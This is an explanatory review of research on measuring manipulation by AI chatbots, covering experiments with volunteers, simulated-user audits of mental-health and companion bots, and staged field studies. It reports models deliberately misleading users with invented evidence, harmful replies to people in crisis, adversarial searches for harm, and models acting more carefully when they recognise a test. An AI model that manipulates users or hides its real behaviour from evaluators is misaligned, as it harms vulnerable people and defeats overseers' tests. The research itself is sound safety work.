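The fourth study is also a useful measure of restraint. It gave four models the same instruction to promote the participant's conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. An automated grader judged from each model's first substantial reply whether it had tried to promote the theory.

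| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims among those supporting its case | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 was told to raise belief in the theory, but it refused outright in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Those arguments are why belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 could clearly change people's minds, so its low score was not due to a lack of skill, though it is less certain that it would have been as good at misleading people if it had tried.

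There were probably about 160 people for each model and instruction, so the true rate for GPT-5.2 could be from about 16% to 28%. That is much lower than the rates for the other three models, but still high for a product with many users. If a company gave GPT-5.2 this instruction, roughly 200,000 of every million conversations would include an attempt to mislead the user.

The instruction was also blatant. Like Claude Haiku in the experiment by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5.2 might refuse it but accept a milder request, such as mentioning a supplement's side effects only briefly. Developers have probably trained their models to be careful with well-known conspiracy theories, and a model may be less careful about a product it has never encountered.

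All four models now have newer successors, and Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while the researchers were collecting data. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models, but the test is easy to repeat. Researchers can even repeat the first part without participants, because a model's first reply shows whether it tries to mislead.

### Hypothetical choices and real donations

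The Google DeepMind experiments had small amounts of money at stake but no clearly harmful option. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, 233 participants chose between one good option and three harmful ones in entirely hypothetical scenarios. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were products that did not exist, were excessive or created dependence. In the emotional scenarios, they were poor ways of coping, such as self-blame.

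In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases after talking to a manipulative chatbot, compared with 28% (36% in the paper's abstract) after talking to a neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42% and 13%. A manipulative chatbot with a list of psychological strategies was no more effective than one with only a hidden goal, which agrees with the Google DeepMind result on policy.

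This design comes closer to measuring outcome harm, because switching to a harmful option is plainly a bad decision. But people make bad decisions more easily when nothing is at stake. A participant who wants to finish may accept the chatbot's suggestion for an imaginary purchase that he would never make with his own money.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* let participants choose an everyday question they might plausibly ask, such as whether to start investing. The chatbot had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful, such as selling a risky product. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Letting people choose the question makes the conversation more realistic, but the study measured only people's beliefs immediately afterwards.

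Researchers can also use a real consequence if it is a good one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, let 2,888 people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some had first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to professional fundraisers and some to a chatbot about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

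These donations were real, so the researchers had no invented charity to disclose afterwards. They could use real money because it went to a good cause and no one could lose more than £1. But the AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, which is mostly rational persuasion. The study shows that an AI can persuade people to give small amounts of real money, but does not show that it could frighten someone into a harmful purchase.

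### Can a small bonus stand in for savings?

A participant in the finance task could lose at most 50 cents of a bonus received minutes earlier. A retired man who asks a chatbot where to put $50,000 has 100,000 times as much to lose. There are equally plausible reasons to expect the experiment to exaggerate the effect of manipulation on him and to understate it.

An experiment with an invented product may exaggerate the effect because people take more care with their savings. A real saver might search for the fund, sleep on the decision or ask a relative. Participants who had to stay in one browser window could do none of this. The Google DeepMind results offer some support for this, because the effects were smaller once money was involved. In finance, the manipulative model got 30 percentage points more people to switch than the cards did, but only 10 points more to stake their bonus. The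 two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the second counts people who backed whatever strategy they had settled on, which depends on their confidence and taste for gambling as well as on the model.

The experiment may understate the effect because high stakes also create fear that manipulation can exploit, as when someone could lose a house rather than 50 cents. *The Hidden Puppet Master* acknowledges that it may have underestimated manipulation by avoiding high-stakes situations. Researchers do not know the direction of the error, so they cannot correct for it.

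Researchers could at least test whether the effect changes as the stakes rise, by randomly assigning participants a bonus of £1, £10 or £50 and paying everyone in full after the debriefing. The bonuses would cost about £20,000 per 1,000 participants. If a £50 bonus halved the effect, a large effect at £1 would be a poor guide to how people would act with their savings at stake. If the effect stayed the same, results from small bonuses would be more credible, although a pension is worth far more than £50.

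A bonus cannot represent a health risk in the same way, because a participant who gives up part of it for a supplement is risking money, and a frightened patient may be risking his life. Raising the bonus makes the participant's decision more serious but doesn't make it more like the patient's.

Positive results from these experiments are therefore more informative than negative ones. If a chatbot with a hidden goal changes the choices of thousands of calm volunteers, a developer has good reason to worry about the people who will use the product. If it doesn't change their choices, as in the health task, frightened patients might still be at risk. King's announcement describes the materials as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but it is safer to rely on its caveat that behaviour in the controlled study does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

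### Can crowd workers stand in for patients?

Crowd workers are convenient participants because thousands are available within days, and being paid to finish gives them a reason to stay. Outside an experiment, a patient can close a chatbot that irritates them or, if frightened, may talk to it all night. Mock-stakes experiments instead set the length of the conversation.

People also differ in how easily an AI can influence them. Costello and colleagues estimated how much each participant's final belief in a theory would differ between hearing the case for it and hearing the case against it. The gap averaged 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to influence, while frequent AI users were harder to influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 72% of participants used AI frequently or daily,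 so its sample may have been somewhat harder to influence than the general public.

The conspiracy study shows that an average from one group can be very inaccurate for another. It does not show that patients belong in the most movable quarter, because it did not examine health. The study also included only people who began unsure. Someone already convinced that a theory is true, or that he has a heart condition, may react quite differently.

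Screening participants makes the problem worse. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. Even among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful financial choices.

To study patients without exposing them to real risk, researchers could give the invented-supplement task to people with insomnia who have already seen a doctor about it. They could leave out claims about heart disease, have a clinician available and tell participants that no supplement in the study is a treatment. The study would not capture the fear of an undiagnosed illness, but it would show whether people with a real complaint respond differently from crowd workers who only picked "sleep" from a list. According to King, Google DeepMind is exploring how to study higher-stakes conversations ethically, including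 those about deeply held personal beliefs.

### Does debriefing work for everyone?

Google DeepMind's debriefing quiz can show that participants know the supplement does not exist, but not that they have stopped worrying about what the chatbot told them.

Costello and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured belief again after the correction. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then read that the AI might have used false or invented information. In a second conversation, GPT-4o received the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second study, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

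On average, the correction more than reversed the harm, but individual results varied. The test statistic in the first study implies that individual changes between the start and the end had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If these changes followed a bell curve, about 4 in 10 people would have left with a stronger belief than they arrived with, and about 2 in 10 would have been more than 10 points higher. Some of this would be ordinary variation, because few people give the same rating twice. But researchers could usefully publish how many participants ended well above their starting point, and offer those people a further correction.

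Other effects may also survive the debriefing. After hearing the case for one theory, participants became more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories and reported more trust in AI. The researchers measured both effects before the correction, but report a third rating, taken after it, only for the theory the participant had discussed. A person could stop believing the claim about chemtrails and remain more suspicious of the government in general.

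Participants gave their final rating straight after the correction, when they had just learned that the researchers had misled them and could easily guess which answer was now expected. Costello and colleagues argue that people in online experiments rarely give answers just to please researchers. Even if that is true, nobody measured whether the correction lasted.

Some evidence suggests that the original influence may fade by itself. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after a political conversation with an AI, the conversation's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. These results are reassuring about a single conversation, but not about months of regular use. Fading also matters less when the person has already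 acted, since a customer frightened into buying a subscription may still be paying for it after the fear has gone.

A debriefing can also overcorrect. Few people would object if participants left slightly more sceptical of a conspiracy theory than they were at the start, since a fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the study as false. But in a study of tax policy or abortion, moving people past their starting point would persuade them a second time. A debriefing on such topics should correct false statements and give the strongest arguments on each side, with the aim of returning people to roughly where they began.

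A debriefing at the end of a study reaches only the participants who finish. Someone who becomes upset and closes the window halfway through may miss the correction to the frightening claim. Researchers can reduce this risk by putting a debriefing link on every page and messaging everyone who drops out. They should also contact all participants a few weeks later, because people may not realise on the day that something the chatbot said will keep them awake at night.

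## Tests on simulated users

A *simulated user* is a language model that researchers have instructed or trained to play a person in conversation with the system under test. Because no real person takes part, nobody needs a debriefing to correct a false belief. Researchers can also put a chatbot in situations that would be indefensible with a real person, such as a conversation with a teenager who is planning suicide. The test shows how the chatbot replies, but the simulated teenager's reactions only approximate what a real teenager would write.

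### How a simulated test works

Suppose researchers want to know whether the supplement chatbot exploits fear. A typical test has five steps:

1. They write a profile of a man who has slept badly for a month, fears for his heart and puts off seeing doctors. The profile also says what he wants from the conversation, such as reassurance.
2. They give the profile to a language model and instruct it to write his messages one at a time, reacting to each reply.
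3. The chatbot answers each message, with its usual hidden instruction to sell the supplement. The conversation runs for perhaps ten exchanges.
4. Another language model, the *judge*, scores each of the chatbot's replies against written criteria, and often the whole conversation too.
5. Clinicians or other people score a sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's scores, and the researchers measure how well the two sets agree.

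They then repeat the test with other profiles, and several times with each profile, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. Every step involves a choice that can decide the result. For example, the man will be frightened if his profile makes him easy to frighten, and the chatbot will look restrained if the judge misses gentle appeals to fear.

### Thirty profiles and nine chatbots

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, applied this procedure to psychiatric risk. Their framework, SIM-VAIL, starts from five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. It combines each of these with six things a person might want from a chatbot:

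- agreement with a distorted belief;
- permission for, or help with, something risky;
- reassurance that makes it easier to avoid a fear;
- a close bond with the chatbot;
- agreement that the symptoms are minor;
- admiration for an extreme state of mind.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. It was told to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure, but never to ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.

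The judge scored 39 kinds of behaviour from 1 to 10. Thirteen concern mental health, including emotionally manipulative language, reinforcing harmful beliefs and encouraging dependence. The main results use an overall score for "concerning behaviour", so they cover manipulation together with many other behaviours.

Scores, where higher is worse, were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Simulated users without any vulnerability received safer replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, which is almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Except for Grok, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

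The best-scoring chatbot was thus the same model that played the users. With GPT-5 as both user and judge, Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that its lead did not come from being tested by models of its own family, since 1.9 is still below 3.02. But they repeated the test only for Sonnet 4.5, so how the other eight chatbots would have scored is unknown. In a separate check, four models gave their own conversations better scores than the other judges did.

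The framework's most useful result is that concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated users had symptoms of mania or psychosis. Replies that each seem supportive can be harmful together, and a test that scores only the first reply would miss this. For example, a chatbot might tell a man in a manic phase that his business idea is exciting, then agree that sleep can wait, then help him plan how to spend his savings.

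Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one safer reply would affect the rest of a conversation. They took the first reply that scored 7 or more on a ten-point scale, replaced it with a safer one and let both versions continue. After this single change, later replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original version, a small improvement that did not clearly fade over five exchanges.

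These scores do not show how often real users encounter such behaviour. A user who is trying to provoke failures may well get more of them than an ordinary user would, although Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor". They also tested the models without the instructions, filters and memory that a finished product may add.

#### How far clinicians agreed

Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. The ratings of two doctors who saw the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. The judge therefore predicts a doctor's rating about as well as another doctor does, but neither predicts it very well. More computing power won't resolve the considerable disagreement among doctors about what counts as an unsafe reply.

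Seventeen of the doctors did not give a specialty, and none of the other ten was a psychiatrist. The doctors rated single exchanges, so their ratings are weak evidence about slow drift. Weilnhammer, who is a psychiatrist, rated 270 whole conversations, and his ratings agreed well with the judge's (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). But he had helped write the profiles, so an outsider's ratings would be more convincing.

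### Changing a single reply

Two simulated users with different profiles write different messages from the start, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by branching conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. Each conversation runs until the chatbot reaches a chosen point, such as refusing to diagnose the teenager. The researchers then copy the conversation and continue each copy with a different reply from the teenager. In one copy she accepts the refusal, in another she rephrases her request, and in another she presses the chatbot emotionally. The copies are identical up to that point, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from her reply.

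The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. When the simulated teenager pushed back, failures rose by 11.8 percentage points on mental health diagnosis and by 11.9 points on help with substance misuse. When she turned down help from other people, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points, with increases in 17 of the 18 chatbots. This kind of failure can be an omission, such as not addressing how much she relies on the chatbot, so it is not always manipulation.

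Adding an instruction that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to avoid fostering dependence cut that 17.6-point rise to 1.6 points. The instruction helped much less with subtler problems. Chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant cases, with or without it.

Across all criteria, the instruction reduced the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any branch of the scenario, so both figures are higher than the rate in a single conversation. Without the instruction, the rate was 19.9% in the branches where the teenager accepted outside help.

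Branching also works only if the chatbot refuses something, because researchers are comparing replies to a refusal. A chatbot that gives every teenager a diagnosis on request is therefore left out of the comparison, although it is worse than one that refuses at first and then gives in under pressure.

Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before replying. Some of it mentioned a risk but skipped a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Such cases are difficult for any test of manipulation, because urging help on someone who has refused it can be a form of pressure, but accepting the refusal may leave a suicidal teenager alone. The criteria count the skipped step as a failure, though a different group of clinicians might reasonably disagree in some cases.

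Ten clinicians checked the judge on 30 conversations. Where a criterion applied, the judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority was 0.66 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), but this figure is based on only 58 cases. Four clinicians also assessed the model that played the teenagers, and rated its messages "very realistic" seven times and "mostly realistic" five times. No teenagers checked the messages, and teenagers may write differently to a chatbot than they talk to clinicians.

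### Testing companion apps from outside

A simulated user can also talk to a finished product through its public website or app. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested companion chatbots this way, without the companies' participation, in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of the researchers work at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean government agency. Their test, MIRROR-Eval, used six invented people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each in two versions, one with thoughts of suicide and one with an explicit plan.

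The researchers collected 120 conversations of 20 exchanges for each of eight chatbots, three of which were characters on Character.AI. GPT-5.4 then counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness, discouraging human contact or describing methods. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
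| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Chatbots could recognise a crisis and still behave harmfully. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations, but produced five or more harmful behaviours in almost as many conversations. The Character.AI characters were worse at recognising more serious danger, fully recognising it in 62–88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts but in only 17–28% of those about a definite plan.

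Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but they did not check how GPT-5.4, the judge, applied them to the conversations. GPT-5.4 may also favour certain writing styles, or models from its own developer, OpenAI. Such errors probably don't explain the large gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and the companion apps, but they could explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

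Testing from outside suits a regulator because it needs no permission and includes whatever filters and hidden instructions the company uses. But it is a poor way to measure restraint, because the tester cannot see whether those instructions tell the chatbot to keep users talking. A harmful reply might come from such an instruction, from weak training or from the script of a character called "Bully Cheerleader". The chatbot might also reply harmlessly because it had no reason to manipulate anyone.

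### Benchmarks for manipulation

The multi-turn benchmark *CogManip* addresses the problem of unseen goals by giving the assistant a private objective in each of its 1,000 scenarios. The scenarios cover emotional support, shopping, life planning, public controversies and decisions where the rules are unclear. A judge scores 15 strategies, including fabrication, false urgency, emotional blackmail and pretended concessions. It reads the assistant's replies and the thoughts the assistant must write down before each reply.

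Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, with totals above 30 out of a possible 150. They are also among the most capable. But GPT-5.4, which is more capable than three of them, scored significantly lower, so skill in conversation does not necessarily come with manipulation.

Another experiment came close to measuring restraint directly. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 to pursue an outcome, such as steering the user towards one option or making the user more dependent. On ten-point scales, DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.70 for fostering dependence and 0.36 for emotional blackmail. When it was told to respect the user's autonomy instead, those scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction noticeably changed how well the simulated user resisted. This suggests that GPT-5.4 did not put effective pressure on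 the user when given the goal, if the simulated user's resistance is a meaningful measure.

Across the whole benchmark, the more a model manipulated, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. But GPT-4o both played the user and judged the manipulation and resistance, so the correlation may mostly reflect a consistent pattern in how GPT-4o represents people's responses to manipulation. Google DeepMind's experiments with real people found no such consistent link.

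Another kind of benchmark looks for the worst a chatbot can do. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated client talk to an AI counsellor and searched for 28 kinds of harm, including gaslighting (making the client doubt his own experience) and encouraging dependence. If a conversation caused too little harm, the benchmark rewrote the client's approach to expose more of his vulnerability and tried again, up to five times. The search succeeded in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the model.

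The tests by Lee and colleagues are a good way to find weaknesses that a developer should fix, but their percentages are a poor estimate of how many customers will encounter those weaknesses. Repeated attempts raise the percentages. If a single attempt worked 40% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts would work 92% of the time, and in these tests later attempts also used what was learned from earlier ones. The threshold for harm was also low, at level 2 on a five-level scale.

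### Manipulation takes two parties

Researchers at Google DeepMind object that manipulation takes two parties, so a conversation between two models leaves out half of what should be studied. They also found that synthetic dialogues contained more manipulative cues than dialogues with real people.

The objection is correct about efficacy. Simulated conversations, however many are run, cannot show whether manipulation changes people or hurts them. A simulated man can write that he is terrified and has ordered the supplement, but no one has felt fear or bought anything. His purchase shows only the model's prediction of what such a man might plausibly do. He also cannot suffer harm in the following weeks.

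The objection is weaker when a test measures propensity. If the chatbot tells a simulated customer that untreated insomnia will kill him, it has attempted manipulation even though the customer isn't real. Researchers can use simulations to record such attempts, see whether they become more frequent during a conversation, and compare the same model with and without a sales goal. If the model could manipulate the customer and has a reason to, but doesn't try, that is some evidence of restraint.

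Even so, a chatbot's propensity to manipulate depends partly on the user. The branching experiments with simulated teenagers show that a chatbot can behave quite differently after a single changed reply. If simulated users write replies that real people wouldn't, the measured propensity will be wrong too, and Google DeepMind's finding suggests that this happens.

The extra cues may arise because simulated users state their fears clearly and stay until the end, which gives a chatbot more openings than a real customer who types three words and leaves. If so, simulated tests overstate how often real users encounter manipulation. This error may affect comparisons between chatbots less than it affects the estimated rates. For example, if two chatbots manipulated users in 20% and 10% of simulated conversations but in 12% and 6% of real ones, the simulation would overstate both rates but still correctly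 identify the worse chatbot.

Researchers could check this by running simulated users through the same invented-supplement task as the volunteers, then comparing the chatbot's tactics and how many switched in each group. A good match would make simulated results more credible for customers with little at stake, but it would not show that the simulation is accurate for a man who believes he is having a heart attack.

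### More realistic simulated users

The doctors who checked SIM-VAIL found its simulated messages convincing and rated only 1% of the exchanges "clearly artificial". But a message can sound genuine even if a real person would not have sent it at that point. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, found that models given only a prompt play users who resist less than real users do, and so expose fewer of a chatbot's faults. Google DeepMind found the opposite error, so researchers can't assume that simulations exaggerate.

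Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, trained a simulator on up to 160,000 real conversations with Ash, the company's mental health chatbot. Training alone made the simulated users repetitive. The researchers therefore added a contest between two models:

1. The simulator produces conversations with the chatbot.
2. A *discriminator*, a model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones, estimates after each user message how likely the conversation is to be real.
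3. For the two messages that look most artificial, the simulator writes eight alternatives.
4. Further training teaches the simulator to prefer alternatives that look more real.
5. The researchers train a new discriminator on the improved conversations and start again.

After three rounds, judges shown a real and a simulated conversation picked the real one 55% of the time, down from 67% before the contest began. Guessing would give 50%. The judges were team members who already knew the simulators' habits, so this was a fairly demanding test.

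The more important check compared the faults exposed by simulated users with those exposed by real ones. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between the two fault rates was 0.53 before the contest and 0.82 after two rounds. The improvement is plausible but not certain, because with only 14 versions the 95% interval for the higher figure runs from about 0.51 to 0.94 and overlaps widely with the interval for the lower one.

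This is still the most direct evidence that simulated users can predict how a chatbot behaves with real ones. It comes from one company's product and covers only people who chose that product and agreed to share their data. It also measures only the faults GPT-5 identified in the chatbot's messages, not what happened to the users afterwards.

In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to model why a person reacts as he does. Their simulator represents a patient as a network of thoughts, feelings, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, joined by arrows. For the sleepless man, fear for his heart might lead to poor sleep, poor sleep to palpitations, and palpitations back to fear. One model, the Observer, draws the network from a written profile, and another, the Actor, uses it to play the patient. The Observer then tries to redraw the network from the conversation alone. Training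 favours conversations that lead the Observer to a network close to the original.

To test the result, 30 mental health professionals and trainees each interviewed four simulated patients, one from SimAI and three from earlier simulators. They gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, but rated it 3.87 for staying in role, below the best earlier simulator's 4.47. Li and colleagues suggest that more varied behaviour can look less consistent. That may be an acceptable trade-off for training clinicians, but it is a bigger problem in a safety test, because a patient who drifts out of role no longer represents the vulnerability under study.

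Li and colleagues also used 42 simulated patients to test how three models respond to signs of psychosis over long conversations. GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, but the researchers say these results hold only if the simulator is valid. Their training method shows only that the conversations fit the network, which may not match any real patient. This matters greatly for manipulation, because if a model put an arrow from fear to buying supplements in the network, that arrow alone will make the simulated man tend to buy them when the chatbot frightens him.

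### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It undermines tests of restraint much more than some tests of ability. A model that writes a fluent appeal to fear during a test is able to write one, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model that holds back only when it recognises a test produces the same transcript as one that always holds back.

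Suppose a model manipulates users in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will measure a manipulation rate of 2.8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The successor looks almost twice as safe, although both models manipulate users in 10% of real conversations.

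In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions while unawareness increased them. The researchers could not rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement. Tests of manipulation have the same weakness, although manipulation is not the same as covert action.

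More recent figures for simulated patients look better. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case of a chatbot recognising the audit in their 810 conversations. If the conversations were independent, this would put the true rate below about 0.4%. However, that limit applies only to recognition that shows in the transcript, and a model can behave more carefully because a conversation resembles a test without mentioning the resemblance.

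The longer conversations that reveal drift may also make it easier for a chatbot to recognize that it is not talking to a person. After two rounds of the contest that Zhu and colleagues ran, their discriminator could still classify 67% of conversations correctly after five user messages and 76% after ten. Unlike a chatbot under test, the discriminator was specially trained for this task, but many chatbots are much more capable models. The format can also be a clue, since few real customers would ask a chatbot to write out its private thoughts before each reply, as *CogManip* does.

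Researchers can reduce the problem by testing through a product's public interface and by starting from real conversations, with the users' consent. They can also check the model's reasoning for signs that it is treating the conversation as a test, or vary how realistic the test looks and see whether the amount of manipulation changes. If manipulation increases as the test becomes more realistic, the original test underestimated it. Otherwise, the original result is more credible, although the model may still have been able to recognise even the most realistic version as a test.

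These problems weaken a positive result much less than a negative one. If a model manipulates even when it might suspect a test, developers have good reason to act.

### Ethical costs that remain

Simulated users can't be hurt, but people still have to read what the chatbots write to them. The 14 annotators who checked *CogManip* scored 1,680 conversations twice, an average of 240 each. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study reviewed about 16 exchanges in a 22-minute session, for $65. Microsoft, which paid for that part of the study, ran it as ordinary product development rather than research on people, which would normally put it outside an ethics board's remit. Reading about suicide and delusions can distress reviewers however the work is classified. Researchers should limit how much each person reads, warn them about the content, and offer counselling, as the red-teaming study with people targeted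 by stereotypes did.

Realistic simulators also need private material. Ash's users gave opt-in consent when they signed up, New York University's review board approved the study, and automated scripts removed names and contact details. But someone who signs up for a mental health chatbot doesn't know what he will confide in it six months later, and an unusual life story can identify a person without his name. Zhu and colleagues have not released the transcripts. A company in their position could also ask users for consent again before training a simulator on especially sensitive conversations.

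SimAI relies on 516 published psychotherapy cases. Li and colleagues are waiting for the publisher's permission before they release the data. Permission would settle the copyright question, but a patient who agreed to appear in a medical journal may not have expected to become the model for a simulated person.

Finally, a company could use a simulator built to detect manipulation to train its chatbot to manipulate. It could let the chatbot talk to millions of simulated lonely people, reward it whenever one stays longer, and keep the tactics that work best. No customer would see the failed attempts, and no ethics board would have to review them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that others could use realistic simulators to train systems for engagement or to manipulate vulnerable people. They have nevertheless published their code, though not the conversations that made their simulator realistic.

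The danger grows with the simulator's accuracy, because a chatbot trained on a more accurate simulated user would learn tricks that work on people rather than mainly on other chatbots. Developers can publish their criteria, results and a sample of conversations, and give the trained simulator only to testers who agree not to use it for training. Mock and colleagues provide their criteria and prompts but withhold the full scenarios and transcripts, and Liao and colleagues share their data only with verified researchers. Such limits make it harder for outsiders to check the results, but they are reasonable for a simulator that closely imitates people in crisis.

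## Field studies in stages and records of real use

Even a chatbot that passes every test on simulated users will eventually talk to real customers. Researchers can make that step safer by supervising a small group of users before thousands use the chatbot on their own. After the product goes on sale, they can also study conversations that customers would have had anyway.

### Widening exposure in steps

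In a *phased study*, researchers widen exposure only after each step has met safety conditions set in advance. Suppose the supplement company wants to release its chatbot with an instruction to sell subscriptions, and claims that the chatbot sells them honestly. A phased study might go as follows, with numbers chosen only as examples.

| Step | Who sees the chatbot's replies | Condition for moving on |
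|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Researchers only, because simulated users write the messages | No manipulative reply in 3,000 independent conversations |
| Silent running | Reviewers only, while human staff answer the real customers | No manipulative reply to 3,000 real messages |
| Supervised use | 50 consenting adults, with trained staff on duty | Within three months, no serious harm, and nobody puts off seeing a doctor because of the chatbot |
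| Wider use | 500 customers, then 5,000, then everyone | Delayed care is no more common than among customers who read a plain leaflet |

During *silent running*, the chatbot receives copies of real customers' messages and writes a reply to each, but no customer sees the replies. Hospitals can test diagnostic software similarly by comparing its answers with the doctors' before any doctor relies on it. Real messages are vaguer and messier than simulated ones, and they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. Customers should still know that a second system is reading what they write.

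Silent running can only test one reply at a time. The man with insomnia answers the staff member's message, so no one learns how he would have reacted to the chatbot's. If the chatbot would have frightened him in its first reply and exploited that fear in its third, reviewers will see only the first. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning behaviour increased as simulated conversations went on, so silent running may miss the worst replies.

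The conditions also let some faulty products through. A chatbot that manipulates in 1 of every 5,000 conversations has a 55% chance of completing 3,000 independent conversations without manipulating anyone, so the company should expand gradually in the later steps and keep checking after each one. It should also repeat the offline tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

Running a study in phases helps protect people from unexpected harm, but it does not justify harming them on purpose. Researchers can therefore use a phased study to test whether a supposedly honest product manipulates people, but not to measure how much damage a manipulative one would do.

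In a supervised trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot, a therapy chatbot, for four weeks or to join a waiting list. The participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be in danger or the chatbot had answered badly, but they read its replies only after participants had received them. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group.

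That trial tested whether Therabot helped people, not whether it manipulated them. Therabot had nothing to sell, so its good behaviour does not show how it would act if it had a reason to manipulate. The trial compared users with people on a waiting list, so it cannot show whether users improved because the therapy was sound or because the chatbot was good at keeping them talking. Only about 105 people used it, so the trial could also have missed a serious harm that affects up to 3% of users. For manipulation research, the trial mainly shows that a chatbot can talk to people with real symptoms under close supervision, which makes it harder to justify leaving such people out of every study.

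### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Researchers can also run a field experiment on hidden influence if the stakes are low enough. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

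After eight weeks, hidden persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to a persuasive conversation, while users of a real chatbot can't be forced to have one.

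If the policy came up for every participant, the average effect of 0.034 means that hidden persuasion was weak, which would be reassuring about any subject. But if it came up for only 1 in 10, an effect of 0.34 on each of those people would give the same average. Hidden persuasion would then be about as strong as open persuasion, and the small average would be reassuring only about subjects that people rarely discuss with a chatbot.

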